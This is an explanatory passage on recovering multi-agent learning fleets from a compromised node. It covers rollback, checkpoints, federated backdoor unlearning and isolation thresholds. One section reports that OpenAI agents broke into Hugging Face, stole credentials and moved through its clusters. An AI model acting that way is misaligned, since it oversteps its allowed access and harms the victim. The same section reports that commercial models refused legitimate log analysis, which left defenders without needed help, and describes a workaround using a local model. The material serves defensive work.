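The learned defenders, trained with PPO, did poorly on their own. The standard inputs didn't include what had happened to their neighbours in earlier steps. When Hicks and colleagues added this information and stopped penalising the learners for messages that had no possible route, the score improved from −7,618 to −6,884. It improved much more when the researchers placed a single learner among 17 hand-written defenders and then gradually increased the number of learners. The best of several mixed teams beat the purely hand-written one by 90 points, or about 2.8 standard errors, which is probably a real but small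 improvement. The policies were small networks that trained for a few hours without a central critic, so these 2023 results don't rule out better performance from newer learned defenders.

The fourth challenge moved to an enterprise network, and Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) designed it to test multi-agent learning. The defending agents divide the network's security zones among themselves. They can restore a single machine to a saved state or block traffic between two zones. Blocking traffic can contain an intruder even if nobody knows which machine it is on, but it also stops legitimate traffic between the zones.

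*Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (2025) compares several learning algorithms in this challenge and looks for gaps between the learned policies and practical defence. Such gaps can arise when the simulator sets the wrong penalty for an action. If the penalty for restoring a machine is small, the defenders may learn to restore healthy machines repeatedly, which would be unacceptable in an office where people lose unsaved work each time.

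### Stopping a machine that moves

Stopping robot 7 ends its harmful driving but may leave it blocking an aisle. If it still obeys commands, the operators should send it to an empty bay before stopping it. Otherwise they have to clear the area and tow it away.

A drone can't simply be switched off in flight, because it may fall. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, describes nets fired at a target from other drones or from guns on the ground. The net jams the propellers and the drone falls, which can injure people below and destroy the drone. The crash may also destroy memory that investigators wanted to copy. Some companies sell parachutes that open automatically when a drone starts to fall.

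Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva (2026), in *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages*, propose a way to hold a hijacked drone in the air. They assume that the attacker controls where the drone tries to go but not its collision avoidance, which runs in a separate low-level layer. The other drones can then push the hijacked one by flying close to it. Its next position is

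$$x' = x + u + g(y),$$

where $x$ is its current position, $u$ the movement that the attacker commands, $y$ the positions of the defending drones and $g(y)$ the total push from its own collision avoidance. The defenders have to choose $y$ before they know $u$, but they know the set $U$ of movements the attacker can command.

The defenders form a "repulsive cage" if $x'$ stays inside a permitted region $\Omega$ for every $u$ in $U$. For a closed convex region, this is the same as requiring, in every direction $v$ of length one,

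$$(x+g(y))^\top v + \sigma_U(v) \le \sigma_\Omega(v),$$

where $\sigma_U(v)$ and $\sigma_\Omega(v)$ are the farthest distances that the two sets reach in direction $v$. In the simulation, the region is a disk with a radius of 1.15, and the attacker can move the drone by up to 0.07 per step. If the disk stands still, the push has to leave the drone within 1.08 of the centre before the attacker's movement is added. A drone 1.0 from the centre needs no push. A drone at the edge needs an inward push of at least 0.07, enough to cancel the attacker's largest outward move.

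Each defender knows its own contribution to the push but not the total, so the defenders estimate the total by averaging with their neighbours. They then agree on the direction in which the drone is closest to escaping and move to strengthen the push against escape in that direction. They can also steer the drone towards a chosen destination, such as a landing site.

Petruzziello and colleagues prove that the defenders' average loss approaches that of a central controller with full information, if the best formation changes slowly enough and the estimation errors stay small. The loss combines the worst possible escape at each step with penalties for moving and for flying too close together. The proof requires this loss to be convex, and they acknowledge that it may not be for real repulsive forces. The theorem also doesn't guarantee containment, because the central controller fails too if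 the defenders can't reach the necessary positions in time, and a brief escape can still happen when the average loss is low.

The only test is a two-dimensional simulation with five defenders, one hijacked drone and one random seed. The method would fail if the malware could switch off collision avoidance, as firmware malware like that in the CAGE challenge might. A second compromised drone among the defenders could also distort the estimate, because they combine their information by plain averaging. In the warehouse, robot 7's teammates could drive it out of the aisle by approaching it, if its safety system moves it away from nearby robots. If the system only brakes, surrounding robot 7 would hold it in place.

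### The order of the steps

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents ran code through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The affected systems were ordinary servers, not a reinforcement learning network, but a learning system would need many of the same containment steps.

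Language models that sort Hugging Face's security alerts helped detect the intrusion by connecting several separate signals. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out, among other things, which credentials the attacker had touched. This took hours rather than the usual days. Speed matters at this point because, unless responders replace every credential, they can revoke only those they know the attacker touched. Commercial models had blocked the analysis because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

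Hugging Face closed the two flaws that had let the agents in, removed the attacker's access, rebuilt the compromised nodes and revoked the affected credentials. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face could revoke stolen credentials without first identifying the intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to have some stolen credentials revoked, Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

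The operators could begin by rejecting robot 7's updates and experience records, which is quick and easy to reverse. They should store the rejected data as evidence. While the robot is still connected, they should send it to an empty bay and stop it there with its computer running.

Next, the operators should revoke the node's credentials and move it to a quarantine network that reaches only the investigators' machines. They should do both at once, because an intruder who notices that one kind of access has failed may use the other to create new accounts or destroy evidence. The investigators can then copy the memory before anyone turns off the power. Copying it before the quarantine would protect the evidence from malware that wipes the disk when it loses contact, but would also leave the intruder connected for longer. If malware is spreading to other robots, the operators should cut the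 connection first and accept that they may lose some evidence.

Before robot 7 reconnects, the operators have to fix the flaw that let the intruder in and replace every key stored on the robot, including any it shared with the others. Otherwise, anyone who copied the old keys can still use them, and the intruder may capture the new keys as they arrive. Once the robot reconnects, the others can receive its updates with a weight of zero for a trial period, so that the operators can compare them with the rest of the fleet's before giving them any weight.

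## Rolling the system back to a clean state

Isolating robot 7 at round 520 leaves the other robots' parameters poisoned, so the operators have to return the whole fleet to a state from before the compromise. They have to decide what to restore, from which date and in what order.

### What needs restoring

| Item | What remains if nobody deals with it |
|---|---|
| Machine image (firmware, operating system, programs) | Malware, scheduled tasks, the intruder's access keys |
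| Credentials | Logins under the robot's name, from any computer |
| Policy and critic parameters | Poisoned behaviour, backdoors |
| Optimiser state | A continued push in the poisoned direction |
| Replay buffer | False records that the learner keeps training on |
| Files made during the infection | Detectors that learned bad driving as normal, notes that agents wrote for themselves |

The operators should restore the machine images and replace the credentials, rather than restore the old ones, on robot 7 and any other machine the malware reached. They should restore the learned items on every node that received robot 7's output, directly or through other nodes, which in the warehouse means all twenty robots.

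The optimiser state is easy to forget. The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into parameter changes, and many optimisers remember earlier gradients. One common type keeps a running average $m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)g$ and moves the parameters by $-\eta m$ at each step. Suppose engineers restore the parameters but leave an average $m_0$ that comes from poisoned gradients, with $\beta = 0.9$. Even if every new gradient were zero, the leftover average would move the parameters by

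$$\eta m_0\,(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots) = 9\,\eta m_0 ,$$

which equals nine full steps in the poisoned direction. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. At the usual setting of 0.999, an average that huge poisoned gradients have inflated takes about 693 steps to fall by half. Until it falls, the learner's steps are too small.

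### Saving all the nodes in a matching state

A checkpoint of the fleet consists of twenty saved states, which must be consistent with one another. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how they can be inconsistent, using two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If the system records the sender while it holds the token, and the channel once the token is on its way, the combined record contains two tokens. If it records the channel before the token leaves and the sender afterwards, the record contains none. In a warehouse, the token could be the job of collecting a parcel. After a restore, two robots might drive to the same shelf, or none might go.

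Their solution uses a special message called a marker. Any process can start a snapshot by recording its own state and then sending a marker on each outgoing channel, ahead of any further messages. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state, records the channel that marker came through as empty, and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels in the same way. On each of its other incoming channels, it keeps a copy of every message that arrives after it recorded its state and before that channel's marker. Those messages were in transit, so they belong to the snapshot.

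Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through the recorded state on the way from its state at the start of the recording to its state at the end. The recorded state is therefore usable even though it may never have existed at any single moment. The proof reorders the real sequence of events by swapping neighbours until every event that occurred before its process recorded its state comes first. The two events in each swap are at different processes, and neither event could have affected the other.

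Robots that exchange parameters in fixed rounds can save their state at the end of a round, when no messages are in transit. Markers are useful for robots that train at their own pace, but the marker algorithm assumes that channels deliver every message in order and that every process follows the rules. An infected robot could record a false state, or it could withhold its marker, and its neighbours would then never finish recording.

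### The domino effect

If each robot saves its state whenever convenient, restoring one robot can force the others to return to earlier and earlier states. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi et al., 2002) explains that a set of saved states is inconsistent if, in those states, one process has received a message that its sender has not yet sent.

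Suppose robots 6 and 7 exchange parameters in every round. Each saves its state every 100 rounds, robot 7 starting at round 100 and robot 6 at round 50. The operators restore robot 7 to round 300. Robot 6's copy from round 350 includes parameters that robot 7 sent after round 300, so robot 6 has to go back to round 250. But robot 7's copy from round 300 includes parameters that robot 6 sent after round 250, so robot 7 has to go back to round 200. Robot 6 then has to go back to round 150, and the process continues until both robots are back at the start, having lost all 520 rounds despite having ten saved copies between them.

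Coordinated checkpoints prevent this. In the simplest version, a coordinator signals every process to stop and save a tentative copy of its state, and makes the copies permanent once every process has confirmed.

Parameters that will be averaged don't need the consistent snapshot that the theory requires. Robot 7's copy from round 300 and robot 6's copy from round 250 both predate the infection, so the robots could resume training from them, with robot 6 fifty rounds behind. Job lists and other records that have to agree still need a consistent snapshot.

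A method from the survey can also trace contamination. Each message carries its sender's number and the number of the sender's current checkpoint interval, and the receiver stores both. After a failure, a program marks the states the failed process lost, then marks every later state that depends on them. If the operators mark everything robot 7 has done since round 340, the same search finds every checkpoint its output may have reached. The warehouse robots communicate so often that the search would mark the whole fleet within five rounds. In a system whose nodes communicate rarely, it could leave many of them unmarked.

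### Choosing a checkpoint

The warehouse fleet saves a joint checkpoint of all its robots every 100 rounds. If the infection began at round 340, the latest clean checkpoint is from round 300, and restoring it at round 520 discards 220 rounds of training. If the investigators can't rule out an infection as early as round 280, it is safer to restore the checkpoint from round 200 and lose 320 rounds.

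| Rounds between checkpoints | Infection at round 340 | Infection possible from round 280 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Restore 200, lose 320 | Restore 200, lose 320 |
| 100 | Restore 300, lose 220 | Restore 200, lose 320 |
| 50 | Restore 300, lose 220 | Restore 250, lose 270 |
| 25 | Restore 325, lose 195 | Restore 275, lose 245 |

A rollback loses the training done between the last clean checkpoint and the infection, plus the training done between the infection and its detection. More frequent checkpoints reduce only the first part, which averages about half the checkpoint interval. For an infection at round 340, saving a checkpoint every 25 rounds instead of every 100 would reduce the loss by 25 rounds, while detecting the infection 100 rounds earlier would reduce it by 100.

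Frequent checkpoints can make recovery harder if the system deletes old ones too soon. Suppose the fleet keeps only its five latest checkpoints, as the relay servers in INTELLECT-2 did. If it saves every 25 rounds, the oldest copy at round 520 is from round 400, so every copy is contaminated and training has to restart from the beginning. With $K$ copies saved $s$ rounds apart, the oldest is always at least $(K-1)s$ rounds old. That minimum age should exceed the longest detection delay the operators want to survive.

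Advice for recovering from crashes can be dangerous when a node has been compromised. Elnozahy and colleagues list as an advantage of coordinated checkpoints that each process has to keep only one permanent copy. One copy is enough after a crash, because people notice a crash quickly and the last copy is still good. Their survey excludes Byzantine failures, in which the last copy may be poisoned. Thinning out old checkpoints gradually would preserve some older copies without using much storage. The fleet could keep every 25th round from the last 100 rounds, every 100th round from the last 1,000, and every 1,000th round before that. Some copies should be signed and stored where no robot can change them.

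The operators also have to decide how much doubt to accept. Let $p$ be the probability that the infection began before the fleet saved checkpoint 300. Restoring that checkpoint costs 220 rounds if it is clean. If it is contaminated and the operators discover this after $L$ more rounds of training, they have to start again from checkpoint 200, so the average cost is

$$220 + p\,(100 + L) .$$

Going straight to checkpoint 200 loses 320 rounds, which is the smaller expected loss when $p > 100/(100+L)$. If the operators would take 220 rounds to notice the mistake, they should choose the older checkpoint when $p$ is above about 31%. If they would take 900 rounds, the threshold is 10%. The calculation leaves out the harm a contaminated fleet would do in the meantime, which is another reason to prefer the older checkpoint.

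Replaying logs can recover some of the lost training. If the system has recorded every message, sensor reading and random number, and the training program can repeat a run exactly, the system can restore checkpoint 300 and replay rounds 301 to 339 without sending a robot onto the floor. This reduces the loss from 220 rounds to about 180. Replay can't go further because the logs include poisoned messages from robot 7 from round 340 onwards.

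### Cleaning the replay buffer

Suppose, as before, that the robots pool their experience in a buffer that holds the last 1,000 rounds. The simplest repair is to return the parameters to round 300 and delete all later records from the buffer. At round 520 this restores the buffer exactly, because it isn't full yet and still holds everything from the first 300 rounds.

Later in training, deletion alone can't restore the old buffer. If the infection came at round 1,340 and the alarm at round 1,520, the buffer would hold rounds 521 to 1,520. Newer records would have replaced rounds 301 to 520, which were still in the buffer at checkpoint 1,300. Moving old records to cheap storage instead of overwriting them makes it possible to restore the buffer, and takes less space than saving a full copy with every checkpoint.

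Deleting everything after round 300 also discards honest experience. Between rounds 340 and 520, robot 7 contributed 180 rounds of records and the other nineteen robots contributed 3,420. If each record is reliably labeled by robot, the operators could delete only robot 7's. Methods such as QMIX can learn from experience collected under an earlier policy, so the rest would still be usable in principle.

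However, the honest records describe an abnormal period, so a restored fleet trained on them could learn to avoid an aisle that robot 7 no longer blocks. If robot 7 also lowered the team's shared reward, every honest record from that time carries the lower reward, even for good actions. It is safer to store these records separately and return them to the buffer only after checking that they don't make the policy worse.

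### FedRecover: estimating what honest nodes would have sent

Retraining from checkpoint 300 requires every robot to collect new experience for 220 rounds. Federated learning researchers have looked for ways to remove an attacker's influence with less work. They usually compare these methods with retraining from the beginning without the malicious nodes, because no later checkpoint can be trusted when the start of the attack is unknown.

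Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce the work that this requires from the honest nodes. During the original training, the server stores the shared model $\bar w_t$ from every round $t$ and the update $\bar g_t^i$ from every node $i$. After detecting the attackers, it returns to the initial model and repeats all the rounds without them. In most rounds it doesn't ask the honest nodes for new updates, but estimates them:

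$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t) .$$

Here $\hat w_t$ is the recovered model, and the matrix $H_t^i$ describes how the node's gradient changes when the parameters change. Suppose the model has one parameter. A node's stored gradient was −4 when the parameter was 1, and we estimate from earlier rounds that its gradient rises by 2 for each unit increase in the parameter. If the recovered parameter is now 2, the estimated gradient is $-4 + 2 \times (2 - 1) = -2$.

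The server approximates the effect of $H_t^i$ from the last two rounds in which the node computed an exact update. To stop errors from building up, the nodes compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. A node also computes an exact update whenever its estimate contains an unusually large value. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires about 222 exact updates from each node, or 11% of the original work.

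Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on four classification tasks with 30 or 100 nodes, combining the nodes' updates by mean, median or trimmed mean. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of the 100 nodes had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1% and the test error to 7%, the same as full retraining, and saved the honest nodes 88% of the computing and communication that retraining would have required. Reusing the honest nodes' stored updates without correcting them gave models that did little better than random guessing. FedRecover also tolerated detection errors, though with the mean it did worse than retraining when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers.

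The savings are for the nodes, but the server does more work and needed up to 200 gigabytes of extra storage in these tests. Cao and colleagues estimate that it would need 100 terabytes for a million nodes that each take part in 100 rounds.

They also prove a limit on the difference between the recovered model and a fully retrained one. After many rounds it is at most

$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}} \approx \frac{2M}{\mu} \quad \text{for small } \eta ,$$

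where $M$ is the largest error in any estimated update and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss function curves upwards. The proof assumes plain averaging, a detector that has found every attacker, and a bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks don't have.

### Crab: storing less and starting later

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a method that stores about 42% as much as FedRecover and doesn't return to the initial model. The server divides training into windows, each ending when the loss has fallen by 10%. In each window, it selects the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most. From each of those rounds, it keeps the 70% of node updates that are closest in direction to the combined update.

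Once the server knows who the attackers are, it adds up how far their stored updates shifted the model over time. It then restores the latest stored model for which this total is at most 30% of the honest nodes' accumulated influence. From there, the honest nodes compute a new update for each stored round. The server uses the direction of the new update and the length of the old one:

$$\tilde U = \lVert U_{\text{old}} \rVert \, \frac{U_{\text{new}}}{\lVert U_{\text{new}} \rVert} .$$

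Jiang and colleagues tested Crab with 20 nodes and 40 rounds of training. When half of the nodes mounted a backdoor attack on a digit classifier, its accuracy fell to 46.69%. Crab raised accuracy to 88.11%, while full retraining reached 93.28%. The backdoor's success rate fell to around 10%, which is roughly chance level because about a tenth of the test images really belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

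The later starting point saved only a few rounds. Crab usually restarted from round 5, 6 or 7 of 40 when there were few attackers, and from round 2 or 3 when half the nodes were malicious. When Jiang and colleagues raised the limit from 30% to 90%, which moves the starting point later, accuracy became unstable and fell noticeably because the restored model already contained the attack.

If attackers dominate the combined update, their updates will also agree with it most, so the storage rule may discard the honest updates the server will need later. Crab's certification theorem bounds the difference between its recovered model and one retrained from the same restored model, so it doesn't limit the poison already in that restored model. The bound also grows with the number of rounds.

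### FAUN: pushing against the attack

FAUN, a method from May 2026, starts from the poisoned model itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, store only the attackers' updates from the last ten rounds before detection, but the server also needs a small set of clean examples. For each attacker $i$, it averages the stored updates into $\bar g^i$. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ that would make this average as harmful as possible on the clean examples:

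$$\delta^i = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(\hat w - \bar g^i - \delta\big) ,$$

where $\hat w$ is the current model and $L$ its loss. The server averages the results $\bar g^i + \delta^i$ over all attackers and subtracts this average from the model in each of the first ten recovery rounds, along with the ordinary step based on the honest nodes' updates. Forty rounds of ordinary training follow.

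The paper's formulas have a sign problem. They subtract the attackers' updates to undo them, but ordinary training also subtracts every update, so subtracting them again would repeat their effect instead of reversing it. For example, if an attacker's update of 2 moved a parameter from 5 to 3, adding 2 would undo it, but the printed formula would move the parameter to 1. The code may use the opposite sign, or the step may work by disrupting the model before the honest nodes retrain it.

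Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits, with six attackers among 20 nodes. The table shows the results for a backdoor attack that had succeeded in 99.8% of cases.

| Method | Attack success left | Accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |

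FedRecover took longer than full retraining because the server spent so much time on its estimates. The 88% saving measures only the nodes' work, so it leaves out this time. Each round of FAUN took slightly longer than a round of retraining, but FAUN was fastest overall because it ran for 50 rounds, while the other methods had a budget of 200. After FAUN, the backdoor still worked in 1.3% of cases on photographs and 2.7% on news articles, compared with 0.2% and 0.7% after retraining.

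FAUN assumes that an attacker's last ten updates resemble its earlier ones. An attacker who planted a backdoor and then behaved honestly for ten rounds would leave the server with nothing useful to reverse. FAUN also needs clean examples, which is another limitation. Cao and colleagues found that a server could repair the model about as well as FedRecover by training on about 1,000 clean digit images alone, though accuracy fell if the mix of digits differed from the original data.

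### Why these results may not carry over to reinforcement learning

All three groups tested their methods on supervised classification, where the model's behavior doesn't change each node's training examples. A stored gradient is therefore still based on the right data, and FedRecover only has to correct it for the change in parameters.

In reinforcement learning, a different past policy would have collected different data. The warehouse robots computed their gradients at round 400 from routes their poisoned policies chose. Clean policies would have chosen other routes, with different obstacles and rewards. For small parameter changes, a correction like FedRecover's might still work on average, since the expected gradient usually changes smoothly with the policy. But the correction would also have to predict how the routes change, and the server would have to estimate this from two exact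 updates, each based on a limited number of random runs.

Engineers can reweight an old rollout as if another policy had produced it. At each step, they divide the new policy's probability of the recorded action by the old policy's, then multiply these ratios over the whole rollout. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the rollout gets a weight of $1.1^{50} \approx 117$, so a few rollouts can dominate the estimate. Reweighting also can't recover experience that was never recorded. If poisoned warehouse robots never entered an aisle, their rollouts can't show what a clean robot would have experienced there. In a fleet of twenty, each robot's rollouts also depend on the other nineteen robots' policies, which would have been different without the attack.

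Crab and FAUN depend less on old gradients because the honest nodes compute new ones. In reinforcement learning, that means collecting new rollouts, which may be the most demanding part of the work. FAUN's clean examples would have to be rollouts from a trusted simulator or from before the infection. If the warehouse operators can date the infection reliably, a simpler option is to restore checkpoint 300 and train normally, which doesn't require estimating what might have happened.

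### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the state of computers but can't undo their effects on the outside world. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which can't take back money it has already paid out. In the warehouse, a rollback can't repair a crushed parcel or recall one that robot 7 sent to the wrong address. The job list from round 300 is out of date because many of its parcels have left the building, so the operators should rebuild it from a stock count. The restored policy may not account for changes since round 300, such as shelves that staff have moved.

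A backup made before the poisoning may still contain the malware. The poisoning began at round 340, but the intruder may have entered the machine at round 150 and waited. A backup from round 300 would then hold clean parameters and an infected operating system. The operators therefore need to choose separate restore points for the parameters and the machine. If they reinstall the machine from trusted software, they don't need to know when the break-in happened. The learned parameters exist only in checkpoints, so the operators have to restore them from one saved before the poisoning.

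Restoring a machine image from before the infection also brings back the weakness that let the intruder in, along with any old passwords stored on the image.

### Official guidance on recovery

NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (SP 800-184; Bartock, Cichonski et al., 2016) addresses these problems for ordinary computer systems and helps organisations write a recovery plan in advance.

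NIST recommends that, before substantial recovery work begins, investigators have a basic idea of what the intruder wanted and be highly confident that they know how the intruder keeps its access. Starting too early can alert the intruder, who may then change methods and become harder to track. Ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, can force an earlier start because the attackers may set a deadline. NIST accepts that an organisation may then have to act on incomplete information. It also recommends planning for offline or off-site copies, because ransomware can encrypt any backup it can reach.

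The order of restoration depends on which systems rely on others. NIST notes that the servers that manage identities and logins often have to be restored first. If an intruder still controls an account that manages those servers, they can keep their access throughout the recovery. NIST also recommends a separate staging system for checking backups before they go back into use, and a way to communicate that doesn't use the compromised network.

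In the warehouse, the operators would therefore start with the login server and any system that distributes software or checkpoints. They can then load checkpoint 300 on an isolated machine, check its signature, and test the policy in a simulator. A policy with a backdoor could pass that test, so the main reason to trust the checkpoint is still its date.

The robots should not exchange parameters until all of them have the restored policy. Suppose the clean value of a parameter is 0, the poisoned value is 1, and the operators have restored ten of the twenty robots when averaging resumes. If each robot gives equal weight to itself and its four neighbours, all twenty robots converge to 0.5, apart from the effect of new learning. The ten restored robots are then partly poisoned again, and the operators have to restart the restoration.

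## Weighing one node's integrity against the network's

In a network of twenty robots, a rollback erases the same rounds of training for all of them, even if malware infected only one. Isolating a robot on a false alarm takes an uninfected robot out of service. Operators therefore need a way to weigh the effects on one node against the effects on the network, and they must decide who may act on the result.

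### Two kinds of integrity

A node has local integrity if it runs the software and parameters its operators intended and nobody else controls it. The network has integrity if the system as a whole still learns and acts correctly. A node can have integrity when the network does not, and vice versa.

Suppose malware makes robot 7 send a wildly wrong update in every round. If the other nineteen robots are honest and the fleet combines updates with a median, the result stays within the range of the honest robots' updates, so the network keeps its integrity even though robot 7 has lost its own. Some systems are designed to rely on this. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes a web service that runs on several machines. A client accepts an answer only after $f+1$ machines have sent the same one, so $f$ compromised machines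 cannot make it accept a false answer, even by working together.

Conversely, a network can fail without an attacker, even when every node is intact. Suppose ten robots run a release that keeps right in the aisles, and the other ten run a newer release that keeps left. The operators approved both, so every robot passes a software check, but the robots block one another all day.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured a similar gap in teams of language-model agents. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers, all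 running the same model as the single agent.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing one agent would not have predicted how the team behaved. Because the goals conflict, a lower score reflects a different trade-off and is not necessarily a mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard.

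### When to isolate a node

Let $p$ be the probability that a node is compromised. Isolating a healthy node costs $C$. Isolating a compromised node avoids harm $H$, after subtracting what the isolation itself costs. Isolation then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and an expected benefit of $pH$, so it is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{H+C}.$$

With $C=1$ and $H=9$, the threshold is 10%.

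Pauker and Kassirer proposed the rule in the 1970s for deciding whether to treat patients with an uncertain diagnosis. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) set out the four losses behind it: those from treating or not treating a sick patient, and those from treating or not treating a healthy one. $H$ is the difference between the two losses for the sick patient, and $C$ is the difference for the healthy one.

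$H$ includes only harm that isolation can still prevent. If robot 7's parameters have already reached the whole fleet when the alarm comes, isolation might prevent 3 units of harm instead of 9, which raises the threshold to 25%.

Alarms don't have to be very accurate to justify isolation. In the earlier example, where 49% of alarms were correct, operators whose threshold for isolation is a 10% chance of infection should isolate every flagged node, although about half of them are healthy. If only one node in a thousand were infected, 9% of alarms would be correct, and the operators should look for more evidence before isolating a flagged node.

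Reversible measures justify lower thresholds because a mistake does less harm. Suppose that ignoring robot 7's updates for an hour does 0.1 units of harm if the robot is healthy. If it is compromised, the measure prevents only 4 units of harm, because it blocks new poisoned updates but doesn't stop the robot from driving badly. The threshold probability of compromise is then $0.1/4.1$, or 2.4%.

This milder option also raises the threshold for taking the robot off the floor, because the alternative is now to ignore its updates rather than do nothing. Compared with ignoring updates, removal avoids 5 more units of harm if the robot is compromised but loses 0.9 more if it is healthy, so the threshold is $0.9/5.9$, about 15% instead of 10%. Between 2.4% and 15%, the operators should ignore the updates and leave the robot working. These figures assume that operators lift the measure after a false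 alarm, which the simple blocking defenders in the CAGE challenge never did.

Hammar and Stadler treat isolation as a decision repeated at every step. A program on each machine uses security alerts to update $b$, the probability that the machine is compromised. Each step with a compromised machine incurs a penalty of $\eta$, and each recovery, which replaces the machine's software with a fresh copy, incurs a penalty of 1. If only the current step mattered, recovery would be worthwhile when $b \ge 1/\eta$. But an infection usually persists if left alone, so recovering now also avoids an expected future penalty $W$, which lowers the threshold to $(1-W)/\eta$.

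They prove that the best strategy is a threshold on $b$ if high-priority alerts become more likely after an intrusion and a few milder conditions hold. If the system also recovers every machine on a fixed schedule, the threshold rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches, because there is less future harm to avoid.

Hammar and Stadler tested ten types of intrusion against a service that started with three machines. With a recovery every 15 minutes, a compromised machine stayed in service for 6.1 minutes on average. The threshold strategy cut this to 1.4 minutes and raised the share of time with correct service from 97% to 99%, but it carried out about 40% more recoveries.

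Operators often don't know $C$ and $H$. A simulator can define them, as CAGE does by deducting a point for each lost message, but a warehouse has no such scoring system. Nixon and colleagues rearrange the rule for such cases. Given $p$, action is worthwhile only if $H/C$ is at least $(1-p)/p$. With $p=20\%$, the harm avoided must be at least four times the harm from a mistaken action, and operators may be able to judge that without putting a number on either.

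The rule also assumes that the costs don't depend on $p$. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) show that it fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, because the calculation then counts that outcome twice. They instead take the diagnosis as certain and set a threshold for the risk of the outcome. This threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes the treatment prevents.

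The rule needs a similar change for the CAGE drones. All of them carry the malware, so $p$ is 1 for every drone, and the simple rule could lead operators to isolate the whole swarm. They should instead use the chance that a drone's malware will activate. If isolating a drone does 4% as much harm as an activation and prevents 80% of activations, the operators should isolate it once that chance exceeds $0.04/0.8$, or 5%.

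The rule fails in a different way when alarms are correlated, because it treats each node separately. Suppose a software update changes how ten robots brake, and the detector flags all ten. If the operators give each robot a 49% chance of being compromised, they would isolate half the fleet under the rule. But the update may explain all ten alarms, and losing ten healthy robots at once could do far more than ten times the harm of losing one. Before isolating several nodes together, operators should look for a common cause and estimate $C$ for the whole group.

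### Removing too many nodes

Suppose 6 of 20 nodes are compromised and the fleet combines updates with a median. The median is safe because the other 14 nodes are honest. A poor detector then flags eight honest nodes and none of the compromised ones, and the operators remove all eight, leaving six honest nodes and six compromised ones. With an even number of values, the median is the average of the middle two, so if the honest nodes report 1.0 and the compromised nodes report −20, the result is −9.5.

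The honest nodes in this fleet initially outnumber the compromised ones by eight. They keep their majority as long as wrong removals exceed correct ones by fewer than eight. A detector whose alarms are correct half the time removes as many honest nodes as compromised ones on average, so the expected lead stays at eight. The majority is at risk when a detector mostly flags honest nodes.

Hammar and Stadler limit removals in advance. Their service needs

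$$N \ge 2f+1+k$$

machines, where up to $f$ may be compromised or crashed and up to $k$ may be out for recovery at the same time. With $N=20$ and $f=6$, $k$ can be at most 7, so the eighth simultaneous removal breaks the condition. For learning robots, even seven may be too many. The service's healthy machines all give identical answers, but honest robots send differing updates. With seven honest nodes against six, the attackers can pull the median down to the lowest honest value.

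An attacker can get healthy nodes removed. Robot 7 could accuse healthy robots, block their paths so that they make odd detours, or send them traffic that sets off their intrusion alarms. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that a flood of false alerts could trigger needless recoveries in their system. The limit $k$ keeps such a flood from emptying the network, but the attacker could then fill all $k$ places with healthy machines and delay the recovery of infected ones. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models the problem as a game in which the attacker also chooses a strategy, and proves that the best responses still use thresholds.

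Another defence, which Clulow and Moore propose in *Suicide for the Common Good*, is to let a node remove another only by giving up its own place in the network. Six compromised nodes could then remove at most six honest ones, and would remove themselves in doing so. The drawback is that an honest node must also leave when it reports an intruder. *Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network* rejects this scheme for soldiers, because they would lose their communications and be unable to do their jobs.

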